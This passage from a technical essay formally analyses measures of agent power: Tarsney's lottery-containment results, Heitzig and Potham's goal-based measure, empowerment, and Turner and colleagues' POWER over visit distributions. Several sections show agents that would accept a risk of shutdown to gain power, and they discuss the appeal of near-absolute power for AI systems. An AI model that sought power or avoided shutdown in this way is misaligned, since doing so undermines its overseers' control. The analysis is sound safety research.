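The agent need not be certain to choose $s$, since it may be indifferent. To guarantee a strict preference, Tarsney introduces a stronger relation, interiority, which requires every lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s')$ to lie in the interior of $\mathcal{L}(s)$. Any sufficiently small change to a lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s')$ then gives another lottery in $\mathcal{L}(s)$. The agent can therefore improve on its favourite lottery at $s'$ by choosing one at $s$ that moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney's second proposition is that the agent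 chooses $s$ with probability 1.

Interiority is a very strong condition because it requires every lottery available at the weaker state to give every outcome a positive probability. A lottery that gives some outcome zero probability lies on the boundary of the set of all lotteries, so it cannot be in the interior of any set of lotteries. The two doors do not meet this condition if there is any third outcome, such as shutdown. That seems right, because an agent that cares only about whether it ends up in shutdown has no reason to prefer $s$ to $s'$.

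### Is the result trivial?

Writing about a similar notion of power, the philosopher Gallow objects that if power's usefulness follows from its definition, the claim that power is useful is easy to establish but uninteresting. Tarsney accepts that his first two propositions are elementary, but gives two reasons to find them interesting anyway.

Agents may risk shutdown to gain power. Suppose an agent values room A at 1, room B at 0.5 and shutdown at 0. It can have $s'$ for certain, or take a gamble that leads to shutdown with probability $p$ and to $s$ otherwise. Its optimal utility is 0.95 at $s$ and 0.9 at $s'$, so it accepts the gamble whenever $p$ is below about 5%. It would accept no risk of shutdown to move from $s$ to $s'$. Under interiority, every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes would accept some small risk of shutdown to gain power.

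The other reason is that the propositions cover several more specific goals that people have expected agents to share, including survival, under the idealisation discussed earlier, and information. Suppose one of two unmarked doors leads to room A and the other to room B, and the agent thinks either arrangement equally likely. If it has to choose without looking, both doors give it even odds. If it can look first, it can be sure of reaching whichever room it chooses, and it can still get even odds by ignoring what it sees. Free information therefore never shrinks an agent's lottery set. Tarsney relates this to Good's theorem that free information never has negative value for an expected utility maximiser. He also suggests that money, energy and computing power may expand the lottery set in every direction, but he considers this link more tenuous.

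Gallow's objection seems fair for one half of the hull theorem, since it is close to a tautology that an agent with more lotteries to choose from does at least as well. The less obvious half is that if neither hull contains the other, some goal favours the first state and another favours the second. A dominance axiom based on lotteries therefore covers exactly the pairs of states on which all utility functions agree.

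### Goals that are either met or missed

The theorem explains why checking every event, such as "A or B", was not enough in the previous section. The best chance of an event is the optimal utility of an agent that values the outcomes in the event at 1 and all others at 0, so events cover only some of the utility functions. Events are enough when there are only two outcomes, because any agent that is not indifferent just wants one of them, but with three outcomes an agent can have a second choice that it values somewhere between the best and the worst.

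A simpler example helps compare measures of power. State $g$ has two actions. One leads to A or B with probability 1/2 each, and the other leads to C for certain. State $h$ has one action, which leads to A or C with probability 1/2 each.

| Event | Best chance from $g$ | Best chance from $h$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1/2 |
| A or B | 1 | 1/2 |
| A or C | 1 | 1 |
| B or C | 1 | 1/2 |

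State $g$ does at least as well as $h$ on every event. But an agent that values A at 1, C at 0.5 and B at 0 gets an expected value of 0.5 from $g$ whichever action it takes, and 0.75 from $h$.

Under Heitzig and Potham's axiom, a person's power increases strictly with the attainability of each goal. They define a goal as a set of states in which it counts as attained, so a goal is an event that a person either attains or does not. A person's capability for a goal is the discounted probability of attaining it. If every set of rooms is a possible goal, the axiom requires a person who always acts optimally to have more power at $g$ than at $h$, because $g$ is at least as good for every event and better for four of them, but someone with the preferences above would rather be at $h$.

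Heitzig and Potham chose this simple notion of a goal because they want a measure that an AI system can infer from the structure of its world model, without knowing what people want. They also note that capabilities lie between 0 and 1, which avoids problems with adding up utilities, such as a "utility monster" whose utility has no upper limit. For the goals they admit, $g$ is better than $h$. But people often have a second choice, and people with such preferences would reject what the axiom implies about this pair.

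The restriction to events also causes the opposite problem. Suppose a state $g^+$ offers the actions at $g$ plus a third that does what the action at $h$ does. The new lottery isn't a mixture of the other two, so the hull grows, and the agent with a second choice can now expect 0.75 instead of 0.5. But the best chance of every event stays the same, so any measure that depends only on these chances gives $g$ and $g^+$ the same power and violates the strict axiom for hulls.

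The weak axiom holds for their measure if the person always acts optimally, since a larger hull never reduces the best chance of an event. It can fail when the person makes mistakes, which they explicitly allow for. From their axioms they derive the formula

$$I = \log_2 \sum_{\text{goals}} C^{\zeta},$$

where $C$ is the capability for each goal and $\zeta > 1$ expresses how much reliability matters. They suggest $\zeta = 2$. Suppose every item on a menu leads to a different outcome, each single outcome is a possible goal, and the person follows the softmax rule with $\beta = 2$, with utility 1 for attaining the goal and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, a menu of six items gives about 1.09 bits of power and a menu of twenty gives only 0.65, because the person more often picks the wrong item. Heitzig and Potham regard this as an advantage, because an AI system that used the measure would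 not overwhelm people with options.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is a third way of turning lotteries into a number. It is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to the resulting states. In the one-choice case, this is the largest mutual information between action and outcome that any distribution over actions can produce. Roughly, it measures how much an observer can learn from the outcome about what the agent did.

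This quantity depends only on the hull and satisfies the weak axiom. To see why, we can use a result by Kemperman, which *The Renyi Capacity and Center* (2016) extends to other kinds of capacity. It says that the capacity of a set of lotteries $K$ equals its radius:

$$\text{capacity}(K) = \min_q \max_{\ell \in K} D(\ell \,\|\, q).$$

Here $D(\ell\|q)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly $q$ predicts an outcome drawn from $\ell$. In the formula, the central lottery is the $q$ that minimizes the largest divergence $D(\ell\|q)$ over all $\ell$ in $K$. *The Augustin Capacity and Center* (2018) interprets the equality as a minimax theorem, since capacity is a maximum over distributions of actions and the radius is a minimum over $q$.

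For a fixed $q$, the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its components. A mixture is therefore never farther from $q$ than its farthest component, so adding mixtures to $K$ leaves the radius unchanged. If one hull contains another, the containing hull's radius is at least as large.

For the two doors, the centre is the lottery with even odds. Each door's lottery diverges from it by $1 - H(0.1) \approx 0.531$ bits at $s$ and $1 - H(0.2) \approx 0.278$ bits at $s'$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. So empowerment correctly ranks $s$ above $s'$. Heitzig and Potham prove that if the goals are single outcomes and the person is fully rational, their measure with $\zeta = 1$ is never below empowerment. Here it gives 0.848 bits at $s$ and 0.678 bits at $s'$.

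However, empowerment violates the strict axiom, as the states $g$ and $g^+$ also show. The two actions at $g$ never lead to the same room, so the outcome always identifies the action, and empowerment is 1 bit. Both actions are 1 bit away from the centre, which is the lottery (0.25, 0.25, 0.5). The third action at $g^+$ is only half a bit away from the centre, so it doesn't increase the radius, and empowerment stays at 1 bit.

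| Measure | $g$ | $g^+$ | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal utility when A, B, C are worth 1, 0, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Optimal utility averaged over independent uniform utilities | 0.646 | 0.656 | 0.5 |
| Heitzig and Potham's power, every non-empty set of rooms a goal, $\zeta = 2$, no discounting | 2.46 bits | 2.46 bits | 1.58 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Only the two measures based on graded utilities change when the new action is added. Heitzig and Potham criticise empowerment for having no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, but on this example their measure also fails to detect the new action. More generally, capacity reduces a set of lotteries to one number. *Channel Inclusion Beyond Discrete Memoryless Channels* (2021) points out that a partial ordering of channels provides information that comparing their capacities or error probabilities does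 not.

### Pairs that no ranking can settle

Containment leaves many pairs of states unranked, including $g$ and $h$. Tarsney considers ranking them by the highest achievable probability of an event, averaged over all events. He then proves that, under his assumptions, no complete ranking can predict what agents with unknown goals would choose.

His proof works for three or more outcomes, and three are enough to see the idea. At one state, the agent can rule out any one outcome, which leaves the other two with probability 1/2 each. At the other state, it can give any one outcome probability 3/5, which leaves the other two with probability 1/5 each.

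| Agent's utilities | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for one outcome, 1 for the others | 1 | 4/5 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the others | 1/2 | 3/5 |

An agent that is easy to please, with only one outcome to avoid, prefers the first state, while an agent that is hard to please, with only one outcome it wants, prefers the second. Some distributions of utilities that satisfy all three of Tarsney's assumptions make nearly every agent easy to please, and others make nearly every agent hard to please. We can't work out which kind of distribution to expect just by treating all outcomes alike. Any complete ranking must place one state above the other or rank them equally, and each of these options leads to wrong predictions for some distributions.

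Measures of power can still assign a number to each state. The average over events is about 0.69 for the first state and 0.65 for the second, and empowerment is about 0.58 bits for the first and 0.21 bits for the second. Both measures rank the first state higher, even though a population of hard-to-please agents would nearly always choose the second. POWER can favour either state, depending on the distribution of rewards. An inclusion-based axiom rightly doesn't rank the two states, because a ranking requires further assumptions about which goals are likely.

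The problem doesn't arise if an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, because its lottery set then contains every possible lottery and therefore every other lottery set. Tarsney calls this absolute power and notes that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an agent can get any outcome with probability at least 0.99, and utilities lie between 0 and 1, no other state can offer it more than 0.01 in additional expected utility. He concludes that his results would be more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing like absolute power and seeking power usually means giving up other things.

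## Can the visit distributions available at one state contain those available at another?

Lotteries over final outcomes suit an agent that reaches one state and stays there. In most MDPs the agent keeps moving and collects rewards along the way, so an option set has to describe what happens over time. The standard description is the visit distribution. With discounting, the set of visit distributions available at one state never contains the set available at another state of the same MDP. Containment seems a natural way to define when one state offers at least as much as another, but a dominance axiom based on it would never apply to two distinct states, so the definition has to be changed.

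### Counting visits

Write $\mathbf{e}_z$ for the vector with a 1 in the entry for state $z$ and 0 everywhere else. If the agent starts at $s$ and follows policy $\pi$, its visit distribution is

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s} = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{e}_{s_t}].$$

A visit distribution lists the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit $t$ steps from now counting as $\gamma^t$ of a visit. Its entries add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The value of a policy is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. The set $F(s)$ of visit distributions available from $s$ therefore determines the optimal value of $s$ for every reward function.

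Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a small deterministic world. Its left side has two states, here called $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$. An agent at $\ell_1$ can stay or move to $\ell_2$, and an agent at $\ell_2$ can only return to $\ell_1$. The right side also has two states, $r_1$ and $r_2$, and an agent at either can stay or move to the other. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the visit distributions are as follows.

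| Start | What the agent does | Visits to the starting state | Visits to the other state |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ | stays | 10 | 0 |
| $\ell_1$ | alternates | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| $r_1$ | stays | 10 | 0 |
| $r_1$ | alternates | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| $r_1$ | moves once, then stays | 1 | 9 |

Turner and colleagues consider only policies that always take the same action in the same state, so their $F(s)$ is a finite list. Oberman allows all policies, including randomised ones, so his $F(s)$ is the convex hull of that list. As with lotteries, taking the hull doesn't change any optimal value, but it does show which options can be the only optimal choice for some reward function. At $r_1$, alternating gives the same visit distribution as choosing "stay" with probability 0.474 and "move once, then stay" otherwise, so no reward function makes alternating the only optimal choice. At $\ell_1$, alternating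 is a corner of the hull, because the agent has no better way to spend time at $\ell_2$. From here on, $F(s)$ means the convex hull.

### Why no state's set contains another's

Oberman and Thorstad both state an order in which $x$ offers at least as much as $x'$ if $F(x)$ contains $F(x')$. Containment means that, for every reward function, the optimal value at $x$ is at least as high as at $x'$.

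But there is always such a reward function. Let $x$ and $x'$ be distinct states, and put a reward of 1 on $x'$ and nothing anywhere else. An agent that starts at $x$ collects nothing until it first arrives at $x'$, which takes at least one step. If $\tau$ is the number of steps it takes, with $\gamma^\tau$ counting as zero if the agent never arrives, then

$$V^*(x) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}] \times V^*(x') \;\le\; \gamma \, V^*(x').$$

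Since $V^*(x')$ is at least 1 and $\gamma$ is below 1, the optimal value is strictly higher at $x'$ than at $x$, so $F(x)$ cannot contain $F(x')$. Swapping the states shows that $F(x')$ cannot contain $F(x)$ either. In the right-hand part of the example, with a reward at $r_2$, the optimal value is 10 at $r_2$ and 9 at $r_1$.

This argument doesn't depend on what the agent can do at the two states. Suppose we add a twin of the two-door state $s$, with the same doors leading to the same rooms with the same probabilities. Neither twin's set of visit distributions contains the other's, though one would expect the twins to tie. The dominance axiom is therefore still vacuous, as it was when the option set consisted of complete histories. This isn't a problem in Thorstad's paper, because he immediately extends the order to sets that match after a relabelling of states, and the theorems he discusses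 use the extended version.

The sets can still overlap. From $r_1$, an agent that moves once and then stays makes 1 visit to $r_1$ and 9 to $r_2$. An agent at $r_2$ can match these numbers on average by moving to $r_1$ for good with probability 1/9 and otherwise staying at $r_2$.

Oberman's $F(x)$ also records which action the agent takes on each visit, and this removes even the overlap. Let $f(z,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $z$, and let $T(y \mid z,a)$ be the probability that this leads to $y$. Every visit to $y$ is either the start or an arrival from the step before, so

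$$\sum_a f(y,a) \;-\; \gamma \sum_{z,a} T(y \mid z,a)\, f(z,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent started at } y,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The left-hand side depends only on the visits, so the visits determine where the agent started. With actions recorded, the option sets of two distinct states therefore have no members in common. In the overlapping case above, the agent from $r_1$ never stays at $r_1$ or returns to it, so the formula for $r_1$ gives $1 - 0 = 1$. The agent from $r_2$ averages 1/9 of a move to $r_1$ and 1 stay there, which gives $1 - 0.9 \times (1/9 + 1) = 0$.

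### Counting from the next step

The proof used a reward for being at $x'$ already. POWER leaves out the current state's reward, and we can do the same to the option set. Subtract the initial visit from each visit distribution and divide by $\gamma$, so that the count starts at the next step:

$$F^{+}(s) = \left\{ \frac{\mathbf{f} - \mathbf{e}_s}{\gamma} : \mathbf{f} \in F(s) \right\}.$$

In the two-door example, door A now gives 9 visits to room A and 1 to room B at $s$, and 8 and 2 at $s'$. Mixing the doors at $s$ in the same proportions as for lotteries reproduces the visits available at $s'$, so $F^{+}(s)$ contains $F^{+}(s')$ and the definition ranks $s$ above $s'$. Only the single visit to the starting state prevented this containment in the original sets.

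An action's one-step law is the distribution over next states that it produces. This kind of containment holds whenever every one-step law at $x'$ is a mixture of one-step laws at $x$. An agent at $x$ can then choose an action at random so that its next state has the same distribution as it would have had from $x'$, and afterwards act as the agent from $x'$ would have.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose that some action at $x'$ has a one-step law that is not a mixture of those at $x$. By the convex-hull theorem, we can attach a number $v(y)$ to each state $y$ such that the average of $v$ under this law is higher than under any law available at $x$. Now define a reward function by

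$$R(z) = v(z) - \gamma \max_a \mathbb{E}_{y \sim T(z,a)}[v(y)].$$

Rearranging this gives the Bellman equation, in which a state's optimal value is its own reward plus $\gamma$ times the best expected optimal value one step later. The equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the optimal value function for $R$. If we count reward from the next step onward, an agent with this reward function then does better from $x'$ than from $x$. Given a reward function and a discount rate, Turner and colleagues use the same construction to build a second reward function that has the same optimal policies at a different discount rate.

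Next-step containment depends only on the one-step laws, and it gives the same ranking for every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. Checking it takes little compute. An MDP with fifty states and two actions per state has 2,450 ordered pairs of distinct states, with two laws to test for each pair, so the check requires 4,900 small linear programs rather than a search through $2^{50}$ policies.

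Any pair that passes the test also satisfies the weak axiom for POWER, whatever the distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues' left-hand states are an example. The agent at $\ell_2$ must go to $\ell_1$, while the agent at $\ell_1$ can go to $\ell_2$ or stay, so the only visit distribution available at $\ell_2$ is also available at $\ell_1$. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER is about 0.588 at $\ell_1$ and 0.579 at $\ell_2$. The two right-hand states have the same visit distributions available, so they tie in POWER, as they should.

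### Delay and waiting

The same test shows that this repair can achieve little. If the agent cannot match the other state's next step exactly, its ability to catch up later makes no difference.

The only law available in the corridor leading to $s$ is to move to $s$ with certainty. An agent at $s$ goes through a door into a room, so it cannot match this law, and an agent in the corridor cannot match the laws available at $s$. Neither state therefore ranks above the other. Ranking $s$ higher would require excluding goals that penalise both rooms, because the corridor is better for those goals.

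A shutdown switch shows the problem more clearly. Suppose that an agent at $x$ can press a switch that leads to the shutdown state $\varnothing$ with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it at $x$, free to try again. If its goal is to be shut down, it gets there on the first try with probability 0.9, on the second with probability 0.09, and so on. Each failed try costs a factor of $\gamma = 0.9$. Relative to an agent that is already in $\varnothing$, and counting from the next step, its score is

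$$0.9 + 0.09 \times 0.9 + 0.009 \times 0.9^2 + \dots = \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.1 \times 0.9} \approx 0.989.$$

The agent falls short by about 1%, so containment fails. If the switch always worked, then whatever else the agent could do at $x$, this definition would rank $x$ at least as high as $\varnothing$, because an agent that can shut itself down for certain in one step can do everything that an agent in shutdown can do.

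Waiting causes a less obvious problem. If we add an action at $s$ that keeps the agent there, the agent can match the corridor's only law by waiting, so $s$ moves above the corridor. But if the agent can also wait at $s'$, then $s$ no longer ranks above $s'$. Waiting at $s'$ adds a law under which the agent is at $s'$ again on the next step, and an agent at $s$ has no way to get there. An agent that wants to remain at $s'$ is better off at $s'$. Leaving out the current state removes only the first visit to $s'$, and the agent can make any number of further visits by waiting.

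This matters outside the example, because agents can often stand still. If an agent at $x'$ can stay there with certainty, next-step containment requires that an agent at $x$ can move to $x'$ with certainty in one step. Suppose a robot can stand still at either of two points ten metres apart and can walk between them. The condition fails in both directions because the robot cannot cover ten metres in one step.

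The loss from a short delay is limited. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction with certainty, the states' POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of the rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, that is 0.1 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 0.001 for $\gamma = 0.999$. The difference disappears as $\gamma$ approaches 1, which suggests comparing states by what happens in the long run.

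### Comparing long-run distributions

The long-run distribution of a policy is the share of time it spends in each state in the limit. Turner and colleagues call it a recurrent state distribution and define it as

$$\mathbf{d}^{\pi,s} = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} (1-\gamma)\, \mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}(\gamma).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ turns discounted visits into shares that add up to 1. In the limit as $\gamma \to 1$, an agent that starts at $\ell_1$ can stay there, which gives $\ell_1$ a share of 1, or alternate, which gives each of the two states a share of 1/2. An agent that starts at $\ell_2$ can get the same two distributions, because the one step it needs to reach $\ell_1$ has no effect on the limiting shares.

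We say $x$ offers at least as much as $x'$ if the hull of its long-run distributions contains that of $x'$. By the convex-hull theorem, this means no reward function allows a higher average reward per step from $x'$ than from $x$. Without a waiting action, the two-door state $s$ still ranks above $s'$, because the long-run share of time spent in each room is the probability of ending up there.

If an agent at $x$ can reach $x'$ with probability 1, it can go there first and then follow any policy available from $x'$. The journey takes a finite number of steps, so it doesn't affect the long-run average. The visit distributions available at $x$ therefore contain those available at $x'$, and delay no longer matters. The switch that works 90% of the time meets this condition, because the chance that it fails $n$ times in a row is $0.1^n$, which goes to zero.

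However, containment fails if the switch can break in a way that the agent cannot undo. Suppose that the switch works with probability 0.9 and otherwise breaks for good, so that the agent can never be shut down. The best long-run share of $\varnothing$ from $x$ is then 0.9, while an agent already in $\varnothing$ has a share of 1. The table compares four switches, with scores relative to an agent already in shutdown.

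| Switch at $x$ | Score at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Best long-run share of shutdown | Does the long-run set at $x$ contain that of shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| works 90% of the time, can retry | 0.989 | 1 | yes |
| works 1% of the time, can retry | 0.092 | 1 | yes |
| works 90% of the time, otherwise breaks for good | 0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| fails once in a million, then breaks for good | 0.999999 | 0.999999 | no |

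In the second and fourth rows, the definition accepts a switch that usually fails and rejects one that fails once in a million, though an agent with any real impatience would much prefer the more reliable switch.

If the agent can stay at a state $x'$ indefinitely, the long-run set of $x$ contains that of $x'$ exactly when an agent at $x$ can reach $x'$ with probability 1. This condition is sufficient for the reason just given. It is also necessary, because staying at $x'$ gives a long-run distribution in which $x'$ has a share of 1, and no mixture of other distributions produces that. Whether the condition holds depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in the estimated probabilities don't change the ranking unless they make an impossible transition appear possible or a possible one appear impossible.

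But the definition also makes states tie whenever the agent can travel between them, however slowly. If a prison cell's door has one chance in a million of opening each day, the prisoner will eventually get out with probability 1. The cell's long-run set therefore contains the outside world's, and the weak axiom requires the prisoner to have at least as much power as someone who is already free. The random slips from the discussion of reachable sets again make all states tie, because an agent that waits long enough will slip into every state with probability 1.

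For an agent that cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future, these ties are correct. POWER at $\gamma = 1$, which Turner and colleagues define as a limit, satisfies the weak axiom under this definition for every bounded distribution of rewards. At smaller discount rates, the axiom can fail. The corridor and $s$ have the same long-run distributions, but with independent uniform rewards and $\gamma = 0.9$, POWER is 0.62 in the corridor and about 0.633 at $s$. Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so a state with strictly more POWER than another in the limit also has more at discount rates close enough to 1, but a tie in the limit doesn't determine how the two states compare at lower discount rates.

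A strict long-run ranking doesn't mean that agents, even very patient ones, will usually go to the higher-ranked state. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent can go north or northeast. The northern state offers every long-run distribution from the northeastern state that could be uniquely best for some reward function, and at least one more. With independent uniform rewards, POWER at $\gamma = 1$ is 3/4 in the north and 2/3 in the northeast. Yet the probability that going north is optimal is only 1/3, because for most reward functions it is a detour. This doesn't contradict the dominance axiom, which concerns how much power a state gives an agent once it is there.

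### Describing outcomes more coarsely

Both repairs so far change which visits count. Another approach is to stop treating every state as a separate outcome. The impossibility proof relied on a goal that rewards $x'$ but not $x$. If no admitted goal can distinguish the two states, the proof doesn't apply.

In the two-door example, we can describe both $s$ and $s'$ as "the hallway" and count visits to the hallway and the two rooms. With the original discounted visits, including the current step, door A gives these numbers:

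| Start | Hallway | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 1 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| $s'$ | 1 | 7.2 | 1.8 |

Picking door A with probability 0.875 at $s$ reproduces the second row exactly, and $s$ ranks above $s'$ even with the current state included.

This also solves the problem with waiting. If the agent can wait at both states, an agent at $s$ can wait whenever an agent at $s'$ would, and both stay in the hallway. When the agent at $s'$ would pick a door, the agent at $s$ picks one with the adjusted probabilities. If we count the corridor as part of the hallway, an agent at $s$ can also match one that starts in the corridor. The agent from the corridor makes 1.9 visits to the hallway before it goes through a door at $s$, and an agent at $s$ can do the same by waiting for one step. An agent in the corridor cannot match everything an agent at $s$ can do, because it cannot reach a room on the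 next step.

Oberman makes comparisons of this kind in a model of a person who takes advice from an AI system. Each situation consists of a task state, which describes the world, and a number between 0 and 1 for how far the person's behaviour follows the advice. The comparisons keep the task state fixed and vary only this number. Utilities depend only on the task state and the person's action, so no utility function can directly reward a particular level of reliance on the advice. If one could, the person would be better placed to satisfy it at that level than at any other, and the impossibility proof would apply again. So although no two distinct states of one MDP can satisfy Oberman's general definition when every state counts as a separate outcome, the paper's later comparisons do not treat every state that way.

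Coarser descriptions don't remove every problem with delay. An agent still pressing the switch is not yet in shutdown under any description that distinguishes the two, so the 90% switch still falls short of containment by the same 1%. The ranking also now depends on the choice of descriptions, which the MDP does not supply. A defensible choice has to come from a view about which differences matter. If $s$ and $s'$ are in different countries, calling both "the hallway" ignores a difference that people may care about, and if every state gets the same description, all states tie.

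None of these changes ranks the original two-door state $s$ above shutdown, because an agent at $s$ can never be shut down. A coarser description could make containment hold only if it gave shutdown and both rooms the same label. Giving shutdown the same label as just one room would not be enough, because an agent at $s$ reaches any particular room with probability at most 0.9. But a single label for all three would treat them as equally good for every purpose. The intuition that $s$ offers more than shutdown requires only that being stuck in a room has the same structure as being stuck in shutdown. Using that similarity requires comparing the sets after exchanging the names of some states, as Turner and colleagues do.

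## What does it prove if one state's future contains a copy of another's?

Suppose that after we swap the names of some states, every visit distribution available at $s'$ is also available at $s$. Then for each reward function that makes $s'$ the better place to be, another function with the same rewards attached to different states makes $s$ better. This lets us compare how many reward functions favour each state, but not determine which state is better for a particular goal. For example, an agent that wants to be shut down is still best off in shutdown. The argument works only if the names are swapped in pairs, and this restriction makes the comparison non-transitive.

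### POWER on the left, on the right and in shutdown

The four states $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ belong to a larger example by Turner and colleagues. The agent starts at $\star$, where it can go left, go right or enter shutdown, and can never return to $\star$. Going left takes it to an entrance $\ell_0$, which leads to $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$. Going right takes it to an entrance $r_0$, which leads to $r_1$ or $r_2$. As before, the agent can stay at $\ell_1$, $r_1$ or $r_2$, but from $\ell_2$ it must go to $\ell_1$.

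For a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, the POWER of a state is

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\big].$$

Without the starting visit, the discounted visits add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front turns the total discounted reward into a weighted average of the rewards the agent collects from the next step on.

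Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.5$. In shutdown the agent collects the same reward forever, which averages 0.5. At $r_1$ it can spend all its time in the better of two states, where the reward averages 2/3.

At $\ell_1$ the agent can be in the better of two states only on every other step. It either stays at $\ell_1$ or alternates, and in both cases it is at $\ell_1$ on steps 2, 4, 6 and so on. Steps 1, 3, 5 and so on carry a share $1/(1+\gamma) = 2/3$ of the weight. POWER at $\ell_1$ is therefore

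$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{1}{2} \approx 0.611.$$

POWER is 0.5 in shutdown, 0.611 at $\ell_1$ and 0.667 at $r_1$, which matches the intuitive order. But other reward distributions can give a different order. For example, if the only reward is 1 at $\ell_2$, POWER is 0.667 at $\ell_1$ and zero at both $r_1$ and shutdown. Turner and colleagues therefore need a way to say that $r_1$ has more POWER in general.

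### What counts as a copy

An involution is a relabelling that swaps pairs of states and leaves the others unchanged. One involution swaps $\ell_1$ with $r_1$ and $\ell_2$ with $r_2$. It turns staying at $\ell_1$ into staying at $r_1$, and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. The agent can do both from $r_1$, so $F(r_1)$ contains a copy of $F(\ell_1)$. In general, a set $A$ contains a copy of a set $B$ if some involution turns every member of $B$ into a member of $A$.

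It is enough for the larger set to contain a copy of the smaller state's non-dominated options, because dominated options never raise the optimal value. A visit distribution is non-dominated if, for some reward function and discount rate, it is strictly better than every other visit distribution available from the same state. Alternating at $r_1$, for example, is dominated. We write $F_{nd}(s)$ for the set of non-dominated visit distributions available from $s$.

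Turner and colleagues look for the copy in their finite list of visit distributions. Looking in the convex hull of that list instead makes copies slightly easier to find and does not affect the proof below.

Relabelling makes it possible to compare distinct states. Without it, $F(s)$ never contains $F(s')$, because starting at $s'$ always earns more of a reward for being at $s'$ than starting at $s$ does. An involution that gives a copy must swap the two starting states. As the discount rate approaches zero, every visit distribution from $s'$ shrinks to a single visit to $s'$, and every one from $s$ shrinks to a single visit to $s$. The same involution has to work at every discount rate, so it must send $s'$ to $s$. A reward for being at $s'$ then becomes a reward for being at $s$, so it no longer rules out containment.

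This requirement can also be stricter than a comparison of POWER needs. If the doors at the two-door state $s$ always work, the agent leaves $s$ after one visit, while an agent in shutdown stays there forever, so $F(s)$ contains no copy of $F(\varnothing)$. But if we count visits from the next step, an agent at $s$ can spend all its time in room A, and swapping room A with shutdown gives a copy. POWER also counts from the next step, so a copy of this kind is enough to compare the POWER of the two states.

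### What "most" means

The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions we can get by relabelling the states. In the eight-state world, for example, the orbit of a reward of 1 on a single state has eight members, one for each state. Turner and colleagues say that $s$ has at least as much POWER as $s'$ for most reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members give strictly more POWER to $s$ as give strictly more to $s'$. They compare this to a vote in which ties do not count. They define "most" in the same way for distributions over reward functions.

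When the reward is 1 on a single state and zero elsewhere, $\ell_1$ and $r_1$ are tied, because each has more POWER for two of the eight possible states. A reward on $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ gives more POWER to $\ell_1$, a reward on $r_1$ or $r_2$ gives more to $r_1$, and a reward on any of the other four states gives both of them zero. The extra option at $r_1$ makes a difference when there are rewards on both sides. For example, if $\gamma = 0.5$ and the rewards are 1 at $\ell_2$, 0.9 at $r_2$ and zero elsewhere, POWER is 0.667 at $\ell_1$ and 0.9 at $r_1$. If the rewards at $\ell_2$ and $r_2$ are swapped, POWER is 0.6 at $\ell_1$ and 1 at $r_1$, so $r_1$ has more POWER in both cases.

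Some distributions, such as independent uniform rewards, don't change when the states are relabelled. The orbit of such a distribution has only one member, so the inequality must hold for the distribution itself. This is why $r_1$ has more POWER than $\ell_1$ in the example with uniform rewards.

### The swap argument

Let $A$ and $B$ be the sets of visit distributions available at $s'$ and $s$, counted from the next step, and let $\phi$ be an involution on states that maps every member of $A$ to a member of $B$. Let $v_A(R)$ be the highest total reward that any member of $A$ gives under $R$, and let $\phi R$ be the reward function $R$ with its states relabeled by $\phi$. Relabeling both the visits and the rewards leaves the total unchanged, so $v_{\phi A}(\phi R) = v_A(R)$.

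Now suppose that $R$ favours the smaller set, so that $v_A(R) > v_B(R)$. Then

$$v_B(\phi R) \;\ge\; v_{\phi A}(\phi R) \;=\; v_A(R) \;>\; v_B(R) \;\ge\; v_{\phi A}(R) \;=\; v_A(\phi R).$$

The two weak inequalities hold because $B$ contains $\phi A$. The last equality holds because applying $\phi$ twice changes nothing, so swapping the visits has the same effect as swapping the rewards. Comparing the two ends shows that $\phi R$ favours $B$.

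The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each orbit has at least as many members that favour $B$ as members that favour $A$. This means $s'$ cannot have the larger count. Turner and colleagues apply the same chain of inequalities to averages over a distribution of reward functions, which proves the result for distributions too.

For example, if $\gamma = 0.5$ and the rewards are 1 at $\ell_2$ and 0.5 at $r_2$, then POWER is 0.667 at $\ell_1$ and 0.5 at $r_1$. After the swap, POWER is 0.333 at $\ell_1$ and 1 at $r_1$. The chain is then $1 \ge 0.667 > 0.5 \ge 0.333$.

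### The power-seeking theorems

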